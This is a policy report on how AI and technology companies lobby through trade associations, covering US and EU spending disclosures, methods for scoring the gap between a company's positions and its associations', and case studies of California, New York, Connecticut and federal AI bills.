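The table combines totals of federal lobbying spending for April to June 2026 from two sources: *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the political reform group Issue One, and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), by Axios.

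| | Issue One | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6m | $5.99m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3m | $3.57m |
| Microsoft | About $3m | $2.69m |
| Anthropic | $1.97m | Nearly $2m |
| OpenAI | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| TechNet | $440,000 | Not given |
| NetChoice | $60,000 | Not given |

Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter and Amazon spent $4.4 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

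On these figures, Meta spent more than 13 times as much as TechNet. But the totals may leave out work in state capitals, where TechNet does much of its work. NetChoice's $60,000 matches what S-3 Group reported receiving. That amount would not cover NetChoice's lawsuits or its testimony in places such as Connecticut.

Issue One also found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists between them. Of these, 31 came from private firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so competitors share outside lobbyists as well as associations.

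The two counts differ for Google and Microsoft, probably because of subsidiaries or outside firms. LinkedIn, for example, belongs to Microsoft but files its own reports. Legilist, a site that republishes lobbying records, lists LinkedIn's spending separately from the fees of the outside firms LinkedIn hires and warns against adding the two. A company's own total is supposed to include those fees but doesn't always, and readers can't tell from the report whether it does.

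Totals for the newer companies vary too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a government watchdog, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from an Albanian news site, put the third quarter at almost $6 million. All three counts may accurately reflect the filings but differ in how they treat outside firms. The upward trend is more reliable than any of the totals, and POGO found that the three companies spent 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

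Adding association spending to company spending creates a similar problem. If a company includes the $80,000 share of its dues in its own lobbying total, and the association also reports spending that money, the combined figure counts it twice. Issue One's total of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026 combines companies and associations, but the overlap is probably small because TechNet and NetChoice together reported only $500,000 in the second quarter. The overlap could be much larger in a total that included the US Chamber.

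### Brussels and Wisconsin

The European Union's Transparency Register covers a group's lobbying of the main EU institutions. Organisations must register before meeting a commissioner or getting an access pass to the European Parliament. The European Commission separately publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Registered organisations list the laws they track, their lobbying staff, the associations they belong to and a range for their annual costs. A reader can therefore check a company's list of associations against an association's list of members, which American reports don't allow. But the register, like the American reports, does not show which member asked an association to take a position.

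The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the register to find that the digital industry's annual lobbying costs rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). A narrower count of large technology companies came to €73 million, with Meta spending the most, at €10 million (Agence Europe, *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*, 2026). Because companies and associations both register, the first total may count some membership dues twice.

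American states have their own disclosure rules, and Wisconsin's are fairly detailed. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *TechNet* page lists the association's lobbyists and individual bills, including one on nude images. Wisconsin lobbyists also report their hours, unlike federal lobbyists. The commission's *Tyler Diers* page shows that TechNet's lobbyist spent five hours communicating with officials and three on other work in the first half of 2025, and none in the second half.

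The eight hours show that an association with lobbyists in every state is not always busy in each of them. They are also a reason to be careful with TechNet's count of 808 state bills in 2025, since many of those bills may have needed little more than reading.

Other states require less disclosure, or different information. According to VPAP, a non-profit that republishes Virginia's public records, TechNet described its business there only as "Issues regarding high technology innovation". Concourse's *NetChoice* page lists $80,000 in lobbying spending by the group in Minnesota in 2025, up from $68,750 in 2024. Calculating a national total would require combining records from 50 systems, some of which record hours, some spending, and some very little.

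### A trip to Austin

Much of what associations do for members never appears in a federal lobbying report. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with Congress and senior officials, so it leaves out lawsuits. It also exempts testimony to congressional committees and comments that an agency has publicly requested, such as CCIA's annual list of foreign trade barriers, though those documents are public.

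Sponsored travel is harder to follow. In May 2026, the ITI Institute, an affiliate of ITI, flew a dozen congressional staff to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the staff met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The staff included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force.

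Four days after the staff returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal AI law. It would require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year, and would stop states from making new AI rules for three years. ITI praised the draft and called for federal preemption.

Despite the suggestive timing, the trip is better evidence of access than of influence over the text, because nobody could have written the 269-page draft in four days. The companies got three days with people who would later handle the bill. Public Citizen, which attacked the draft for taking power from the states, had no comparable event.

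Federal law bars registered lobbyists from giving congressional staff travel that breaks House or Senate rules. House rules generally allow organisations that employ lobbyists to sponsor only one-day trips, but let other groups sponsor longer ones. This may be why an institute sponsored the trip instead of ITI. Staff have to disclose such trips to Congress, so a reporter can find them, but someone who read only ITI's lobbying report would probably miss this one.

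Election spending is also reported separately. AI companies and wealthy people in the industry have given more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups for the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, according to POGO. Lobbyists' half-yearly reports cover donations to candidates and parties but not to super PACs, which report their donors to the election regulator.

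### What companies publish, and what shareholders have asked for

Companies can disclose their memberships even when the law doesn't require it. Google and Meta publish lists of groups they support, but not how much they pay each one. Amazon lists groups that received at least $10,000 from its American policy office. Microsoft has reported how much of its larger dues went to lobbying. Such lists can fill gaps in the associations' own pages, including some about Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish anything comparable, although Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action.

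A membership list that omits payment amounts shows only that a company belongs to a group. Google might pay one association $20,000 and another $2 million, and the list would show both memberships the same way.

Investors have repeatedly asked Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to publish more about their lobbying, including payments to associations. In 2022, such a proposal failed at Amazon with support from nearly half the votes cast. These proposals have much less chance at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold shares with extra votes. If insiders control 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal, it will get only 20% even when half of all other votes support it. A low result at Meta is therefore weak evidence that ordinary investors are content. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time, so their investors had no such public vote.

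### How much more should associations disclose?

The easiest reform would be to make lobbyists report what they asked for, as Ireland already does. In *DBI Advisory & Services Company Limited*, a return on the public register Lobbying.ie, the association Digital Business Ireland reported that it had sought support for AI adoption and changes to a voucher scheme in the 2026 budget. It also reported 31 to 50 emails, two to five meetings and the officials involved.

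This reform could work even though positions change during negotiations, which associations could raise as an objection. California's committees use labels such as "oppose unless amended", and an association that has written to a legislator has already decided what it wants. The reform would also raise few privacy concerns because it would not expose any member.

Requiring companies to publish their dues to each association, and the share spent on lobbying, would reveal more. Legislators could see that a company paid for much of an association's lobbying, though not whether it agreed with a particular letter. Companies already need the lobbying share for their taxes, so the extra work would be small.

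Requiring associations to name the members that asked for each position would reveal the most, but the case against it is also the strongest. In 1958, the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had faced violence and lost their jobs. In 2021, the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. Courts have been more tolerant of lobbying disclosure. In 2009, a federal appeals court rejected the National Association of Manufacturers' challenge to the rule on naming active funders.

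The San Francisco ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon suggests that retaliation is a real risk, though a technology company in NetChoice has much less to fear than an NAACP member did in 1950s Alabama. Other contractors might have been unwilling to support the associations' letters and briefs if the government could have seen who asked for them. A disclosure rule could exempt members that show a real risk of retaliation, as courts already do in some cases.

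There is a practical difficulty too, because a rule that exposed requests would miss any large member whose wishes the staff had anticipated.

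## How can the gap between a company and its associations be measured?

To measure the gap, someone has to read and score what the company and its association each said about a policy, because lobbying reports rarely reveal what either asked for. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes the most developed way of doing this, which the non-profit has applied to climate policy since 2015. Toenshoff's findings about consumer-facing companies are based on InfluenceMap's scores.

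### From documents to a score

InfluenceMap covers more than 1,000 companies and about 330 associations. For each, analysts collect up to several hundred pieces of public evidence, such as consultation responses, statements by chief executives, social media posts and press reports. They add documents that governments release under freedom of information laws.

The analysts score each piece from −2 to +2. A company gets +2 for strongly supporting a government proposal or asking for a stricter one, +1 for general support and 0 if its view is unclear. It gets −1 for being unsupportive or attaching conditions that would weaken the proposal, and −2 for opposing it. TechNet's stance on SB 53, "oppose unless amended", could be −1 or −2, depending on how much of the bill the analyst thought the amendments would remove.

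The analysts sort the scores by topic, such as carbon taxes, and by type of source. Consultation responses and statements by top managers count most, and positions on specific policies count more than general remarks about climate change. The analysts exclude evidence older than five years. They then combine the weighted scores into one score from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying.

Analysts score associations by the same process, then rate each company's closeness to each of its associations from 1 to 10. The rating is higher if the company has a board seat or the association has few members, and lower if the company has clearly and publicly disagreed with the association. Analysts also rate each association's power after surveying businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups. A company's second score is the average of its associations' scores, adjusted for closeness and power.

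InfluenceMap combines the two scores into a grade from A+ to F. Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large polluters to cut emissions, treats B or better as alignment with climate science and D or worse as misalignment (InfluenceMap, 2024). The grade is convenient for investors but hides the position gap. If the two scores counted equally, a company scoring 90 whose associations score 40 would get the same grade as one scoring 65 whose associations also score 65.

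### An invented AI example

Suppose a company belongs to two associations, A and B, and a legislature considers four AI safety bills. The company sits on A's board, so A counts twice as much as B.

| | Weight | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | | +2 | Silent | Silent | +1 | 1.5 |
| Association A | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Association B | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

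The weighted association score is:

(2 × −1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (2 + 1) = −0.67

The gap is therefore 1.5 − (−0.67) = 2.17, out of a possible 4. But this figure compares the company's views on two bills with the associations' views on four, and other ways of handling the company's silence give quite different results.

| Treatment of the two silences | Company | Associations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the company's average only | 1.5 | −0.67 | 2.17 |
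| Leave bills 2 and 3 out for everyone | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1.67 |
| Count silence as 0 | 0.75 | −0.67 | 1.42 |
| Give the company association A's scores | 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 |

Excluding bills 2 and 3 for everyone understates the gap between the public positions of the company and its associations, because the associations were most hostile to those two bills. If they had been friendliest to those bills, excluding them would have overstated the gap. Counting silence as 0 is worse because it treats a company as neutral when it may have left the lobbying to its association.

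InfluenceMap's method is closest to the one that gives 2.17, because missing evidence has no net effect on its scores. The 2.17 figure is the best single measure of strategic silence but a poor measure of disagreement, since the company may have agreed with association A about bills 2 and 3. A careful index would include both 2.17 and 1.67, along with the number of silences.

The closeness rating also has an odd effect, because changing it can shrink the gap even when nobody has changed their lobbying. If the company publicly disagreed with association A and the analyst cut A's weight from 2 to 1, the gap would fall from 2.17 to 2.

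### Databases of money

Nobody appears to publish scores like these for AI. Most of the existing databases track money or people, and a few track companies' positions.

The Tech Transparency Project runs a searchable database of groups that technology companies fund, built from lists the companies choose to publish. When the database launched, the project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) counted 771 groups that Google, Facebook or Amazon had funded since 2015, including 58 funded by all three. The conservative American Principles Project (2021) had launched a similar database a month earlier, with a browser extension that flagged funded groups on Twitter.

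Google's lists of the groups it funds are an unreliable record of its funding. Tech Transparency Project's *Google’s Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) found that Google had removed 214 groups and added 101 in the latest update, but could not establish whether Google had stopped funding the 214 or only stopped naming them. The lists can also include groups that Google no longer funds. The Future of Music Coalition said Google kept listing it after its funding had ended in 2016.

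The Tech Transparency Project takes no corporate donations and names Omidyar Network and Open Society Foundations among its funders. However, Fortune (2016) reported that the parent organisation of its forerunner, the Google Transparency Project, refused to say who paid for that project, and that Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, then acknowledged that it had contributed.

In Brussels, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl add up the budgets that lobbyists declare in the EU's Transparency Register. Their 2026 edition covers 173 companies and associations that spent a total of €381.75 million, 50% more than in 2020, according to Agence Europe. Budgets often rise at both associations and their member companies. *Lobby League 2026* (LobbyControl, 2026) lists the US Chamber of Commerce, Amazon, Apple and Google among the organisations whose budgets grew by at least €1 million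 in a year. Euronews (2025) reported an increase of €1.2 million at Digital Europe, an association whose members include many of the biggest technology companies.

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and so have an interest in reporting a large total, but they call this one an underestimate. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that the law does not require lobbyists to register and that the register lacks effective sanctions. In January 2026 the two groups also looked at the content of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's plan to reopen its AI and data laws. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*, they argued that the plan was largely the result of lobbying by technology companies and their associations.

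The newer American efforts also mainly track money. Common Dreams' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) describes AI Money Watch, which the progressive group Demand Progress launched in June. The site tracks Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by co-founders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

### Databases of people and tactics

Public Citizen ranks organisations by how many lobbyists they had working on AI. The US Chamber came first in 2025 with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. But a headcount doesn't show what the lobbyists wanted. Bloomberg Government's AI Influence Map, which its journalists presented in *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), charts connections between companies, lobbying firms and other influential players. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, has a database of people it calls "AI villains", according to Common Dreams.

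Searching lobbying reports by computer doesn't solve the problem. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier looked for filings on federal preemption of state AI laws and found that nearly all the matches were irrelevant. Most of the older matches concerned preemption of rules for banks and other financial companies.

Journalists in several countries have built a database of lobbying that includes indirect methods. Nieman Reports' *Journalists From Across the Globe Join Forces to Investigate Big Tech Lobby* says the database holds 2,977 lobbying actions from 2019 to 2025, in 11 countries and the EU, and that the team looked for astroturfing and the hiring of former officials. The project also disclosed money its partners had received from technology companies. According to CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, one Canadian partner received about CAD $55,000 from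 Amazon's cloud business, and Tech Policy Press received $50,000 from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google.

### Trackers and grades of policy positions

Press comparisons of developers' positions are useful but go out of date quickly. *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation* appeared in Fast Company Middle East in July 2026, the same month Anthropic promised Public First Action another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. The article compares the companies with one another but not with their associations.

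The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to grading lobbying. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators, one of which covers policy engagement, including participation in trade associations that lobby on safety. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company. They don't grade lobbying separately, because it is one of ten indicators in the "Information Sharing" category. Each expert decides how much it counts, so a company could do well in the category by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot. Anthropic got B+ in the category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B−, and Meta D+.

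The index includes association lobbying, but not consistently. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a safety bill for frontier models. For Google and Meta, the Future of Life Institute recorded only that CCIA, which both belong to, had opposed the bill. In the worked example, the gap was smallest, at 0.67, when a company that had taken no position was assumed to share its association's. An index that always made this assumption could not detect a company that disagreed with its association without saying so publicly.

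The evidence sheet for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google alone, although TechNet had also announced OpenAI and Anthropic as members. For New York's RAISE Act, the institute lists CCIA's opposition under Meta. Google also belongs to CCIA, but under Google the institute reports only that an industry group "with ties to Google" opposed the bill. A reader would conclude that Meta had done more than Google, which the evidence may not justify.

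Even a company's own letter can be hard to classify. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom, urging him to align California with federal and global rules instead of adding separate requirements. The institute filed the letter under preemption and recorded "no public stance" on SB 53, but at least one other tracker counted the letter as opposition to the bill.

### Who decides which position is good?

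InfluenceMap compares each position with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body, or with a government's proposal, to avoid judging climate policies itself. It prefers a proposal's original version, before industry has had much chance to change it. Governments agreed in Paris to limit warming, so analysts can use the IPCC's findings to ask which policies would meet that goal, even though the panel doesn't tell governments what to do.

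AI policy has no agreed goal against which to measure companies and their associations. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the science without recommending policies, and governments have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reserves its A grade for companies that advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards". The institute itself campaigns for such standards, as does Encode, which was founded by one of the index's seven experts. The index also credits companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised.

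Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, would reverse some of these grades. He argues that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to get rules that lock out smaller competitors. If so, endorsing a safety bill could be self-serving lobbying. Mistral came last in the index, so he has an interest in saying this, but choosing experts who already disagree with him can't settle whether he is right.

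Measuring a gap is easier than grading a company because nobody has to decide which side is right. An analyst can score support for each bill as written and take the difference between the company and its associations, ignoring its direction. In the worked example, the difference is 2.33 on bill 1 and 1 on bill 4, which again averages 1.67. This method would work equally well for a preemption bill, which some people consider good for safety and others harmful. It would not show whether associations lean towards weaker regulation, which is what most users of an index want to know.

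### Hidden lobbying, changing members and famous bills

InfluenceMap acknowledges that it misses private meetings and payments, so even a very large gap could mean either deniability or honest disagreement.

Memberships also change during the year. An index that recorded them only each January would either count ITI's letter on chip exports against Anthropic or leave out Anthropic's membership, which lasted until September. InfluenceMap updates its profiles of less active organisations once a year, which would be too infrequent to track these changes.

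The choice of bills may distort the result most of all. The Future of Life Institute tracks SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, preemption and the EU's AI Act, all prominent disputes about regulating AI. Suppose a company and its association disagree on 10 bills out of 100. If an index covers the eight most famous bills and six of them are among those 10, it will show disagreement on 75% of bills when the true figure is 10%.

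### The minimum data for a fair measure

A fair measure for AI would need at least five kinds of data, most of which already exist somewhere.

| Data | Where to find it now |
|---|---|
| A random sample of AI bills on which an association took a position | Committee analyses in California; less complete elsewhere |
| Each side's letters and testimony, with the version of the bill they addressed | Mostly public but scattered |
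| The dates when each company joined and left, and its board or committee seats | Some associations' websites, usually without dates |
| What each company pays, at least as a range | Usually known only to the company and the association |
| Each company's answer when asked if it agreed with its association | Apparently nobody asks systematically |

Two people should score every document independently, without seeing who wrote it where practical, and publish how often they disagreed. They should also compare positions on the same version of a bill. Comparing Anthropic's endorsement of the amended SB 53 with a letter about the earlier text, for example, would exaggerate the gap.

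Asking companies directly whether they agree with their associations' positions could help measure the gap. Five of the nine developers completed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which covered whistleblowing, safety testing and internal use of models but had no section on trade associations. A company could answer falsely, but a statement that it agreed with a particular letter would be difficult to disown later. If it declined to answer, the refusal would at least show that it had been asked and had chosen to stay silent.

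## Does lobbying through associations change policy?

When a bill fails, an association that opposed it may have caused the failure, joined a side that was already winning, or made no difference. Telling these apart requires knowing what would have happened without the association, which nobody can observe.

Most bills fail anyway. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At that rate, an association that picked bills to oppose at random and did nothing more would see about 88% of them fail. But associations put most effort into bills that look likely to pass, so a low success rate can hide real influence.

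### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

Opponents can stop a bill in committee, on the floor of either chamber or at the governor's desk, so its supporters have to win at every stage. If a bill faces five decisions and has an 80% chance of passing each, it has about a 33% chance of becoming law. If opponents cut its chance at one stage to 40%, the overall chance halves to 16%. If supporters instead make one stage certain, the overall chance rises only to 41%.

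Opponents can also weaken a bill until its author gives up. Josh Lowenthal, a California Assembly member, wrote a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. After it reached the state Senate, the maximum fine fell to $250,000 and the legal threshold for imposing it rose. Lowenthal thought the amended bill was too weak and shelved it in the last hours of the session, Pluribus News reported.

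Passing a new law is harder for an association than blocking one, because a bill has to survive every stage of the legislative process. Groups that block bills in Sacramento may therefore fail to win a federal law that preempts state rules, even with the same lobbyists and arguments.

### What general studies have found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, is one of the largest studies of American lobbying. It followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that policy did not change on most of them. The side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win. Lobbying could still have an effect, because well-funded groups often oppose each other and their efforts may cancel out.

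Research on coalitions is also mixed. Dodyk's *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (2024) reports that early studies found either no link or a negative link between lobbying in a coalition and success. Later studies found that coalitions succeed under certain conditions. For example, Nelson and Yackee (2012) concluded that coalitions influenced American agencies' rules when their members agreed and some could supply technical information.

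A coalition's mix of members can also affect its success. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that united different interests, such as businesses and charities, were more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less successful on issues that attracted few. Junk suggests that politicians worry more about lacking broad support when many groups are watching.

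*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions dominated by business. Haeder and Yackee found that the White House's review of agencies' rules was more favourable to business. Among more than 1,500 regulations, rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups had lobbied.

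A letter from five technology associations is not diverse in Junk's or Dwidar's sense, however many companies the associations represent. Junk's and Dwidar's findings suggest that such a letter would be more effective on an obscure procurement rule than on a famous bill about children. But all these studies are observational, and groups may join a coalition because they expect it to win. Dwidar, Nelson and Yackee, and Haeder and Yackee studied agencies, whose officials must consider public comments, whereas legislators can ignore a letter.

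Dodyk's model gives another reason to distrust even influential coalitions. Two groups research the quality of a policy and choose what to show an official. If the official has a good alternative, one favourable study won't be persuasive enough, so the groups pool their evidence and the official learns more. If the alternative is poor, one favourable study may be enough. In that case, groups that lobby separately compete, which pushes them to reveal what they know, but a coalition can hide its bad results.

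With the values from Dodyk's illustration, a policy has a 25% chance of being good, and one favourable study raises that to 60%. If a second study is unfavourable, the chance should fall to about 33%. If a coalition hides the second study, an official who trusts it will still put the chance at 60%. An official who suspects the coalition may have hidden a study should put the chance at about 51%.

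Spillman, the sociologist, told Pluribus News that there is no firm evidence that associations directly raise their members' profits, and none of this research contradicts that. But an association could change policy without raising profits, for instance by winning a delay that helps every competitor equally.

### The record on AI bills

The table covers the main disputes in which several associations took the same side. "Won changes" means the final text moved towards what they asked for, whether or not their lobbying caused the change.

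| Measure | What the associations wanted | Outcome | Result for them | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Defeat | Vetoed | Won | Developers and members of Congress also objected |
| Federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Passage | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 | Lost | State officials and some Republicans opposed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Amendments | Signed in a weaker form | Won changes | Its author wanted to avoid another veto |
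| California's AB 1064, 2025 | Defeat | Narrowed, then vetoed | Won | OpenAI lobbied too, and the governor feared a ban on teenagers' use |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Defeat | Signed with amendments | Won changes | The governor wanted to match California |
| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | Veto | Signed | Lost | The governor's view of AI bills may have changed |
| California's SB 1119, 2026 | Amendments | Signed after amendments | Won changes | Developers negotiated directly |
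| Federal preemption, to November 2026 | One national standard | An executive order, but no law | Mostly lost | Congress is divided |

Associations did best when a governor already had doubts. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Industry groups had made much the same objection, but so had others, and he may have reached that view himself. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after winning amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million, but the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed.

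Two bills on children's use of chatbots make a better comparison, because Newsom decided both on 13 October 2025. Technology groups had asked him to veto both, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. He vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243, which required safeguards but did not keep children away from chatbots. The groups' opposition cannot explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. It may have influenced the bills earlier, since legislators had already softened both.

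Legislators removed third-party audits from SB 243, according to *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025). The official summary of AB 1064 stated that senators had removed several provisions that "raised opposition concerns" (California Legislature, 2025). This is unusually direct evidence that opponents changed a bill, though it doesn't separate the associations' influence from that of OpenAI, which also opposed the bill.

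Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, resisted broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, which industry groups also opposed. On 7 May 2026, CCIA asked him to veto a third bill, SB 5, but he signed it. This suggests that the associations' opposition did not cause his earlier resistance, unless SB 5 was much milder or the politics had changed.

### Preemption at the end of 2026

The associations' largest defeat came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate dropped the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can discourage states but cannot repeal their laws. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC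 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal law, with its three-year bar on new state rules, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2026, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would remain in force.

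A floor gives developers a national minimum but still allows the differing state rules above it that the associations wanted to end. CCIA's chief economist had estimated that full preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. It evidently did not persuade Trahan, and Democrats will control the House from January.

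### Following the requests on SB 1119

Changes to a bill's wording are better evidence of influence than its passage or defeat. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, SIIA and two other groups opposed SB 1119, the new bill on children's chatbots, unless legislators amended it. Their letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), sets out their objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records later objections, including TechNet's. The table compares these objections with the law Newsom signed on 10 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

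| What the associations asked for | What the law says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define privacy harm and discrimination by existing law | Uses almost exactly the words they suggested | Granted |
| Limit data rules to what the chatbot collects | Covers information "gathered through the companion chatbot" | Granted |
| Remove overlap with SB 243 | Deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors | Granted |
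| Replace the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies | Bans "excessive praise or flattery" instead | Partly granted |
| Make risk assessments less frequent | Requires one before each new or substantially changed chatbot, not every year | Partly granted |
| Restrict audits and access to their results | Keeps audits, but the attorney general needs a reason to see a report | Partly granted |
| Define emotional harm more concretely | Keeps the test of harm to "a reasonable child" | Refused |

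The wording on privacy and discrimination was in the bill by 25 June, ten weeks after the letter, so the associations probably had some effect on it. But the change is small, and a careful lawyer might have made it anyway. After reading the letters, the committee's staff recommended that the bill's author consider changes to the definition of sycophancy and to the overlap with SB 243.

The other side also won changes. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Parent Collective wanted a clear ban on simulated intimacy, and the final law prohibits chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support.

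Companies also lobbied for themselves. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from most of the law, though it must still check ages and publicly describe how it does so. That exemption is much easier to trace to one company than anything in the associations' letter.

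On Friday 28 August, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI's letter of support has the same date as these amendments. Sam Altman had tried to reach Newsom that week, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Google, Meta and Amazon all have ties to CCIA, which had signed the April letter, so even a change that matched the April letter could have come from a member's own lobbyist.

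An association's change of position on a bill sometimes links an amendment to its lobbying. CalChamber (2026) reported that it moved from opposing AB 1979, a bill on AI in health care, to neutral after amendments eased the oversight duties and replaced the liability provisions. The Chamber has reason to advertise a success, but its move to neutral confirms at least that it wanted the amendments.

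### When a member supports the bill

An association's claim that a bill is unworkable should be less convincing if a company the bill covers says it can comply. California's record fits this. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had only lukewarm support from Anthropic, and AB 1064, which OpenAI opposed. He signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, and SB 1119, which OpenAI endorsed.

But legislators had weakened SB 53 and SB 1119 before the companies endorsed them, and a company may endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass. SB 1119 was already popular when OpenAI wrote its letter. The state Senate had approved it 39 to 0 months earlier, in May, and it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT.

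Officials have said little in public about whether a member's support changed their view of its association. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that after the signing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, spoke about the mental health crisis among young people. Lecher, not Bauer-Kahan, remarked that even OpenAI supported the law. A year earlier, after the veto of AB 1064, her staff put OpenAI's lobbying in the headline of their response, *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025). She evidently paid attention to the company's own actions.

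A member's support for a bill does not answer every objection to it. The American Innovators Network argued that audits and risk assessments under SB 1119 would cost startups disproportionately. OpenAI's willingness to pay for an audit does not show that a company with ten employees could afford one, and it may strengthen the suspicion that large companies benefit from expensive rules.

### Is this lobbying good for the public?

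Associations told Pluribus News that they help legislators pass workable, constitutional laws. The April letter on SB 1119 partly supports this. Its signers pointed out that the bill switched between "child" and "user", which could have accidentally imposed duties towards adults, and that its data rules covered any information about a child from any source. Legislators fixed both problems, probably without removing any protection that parents would have missed.

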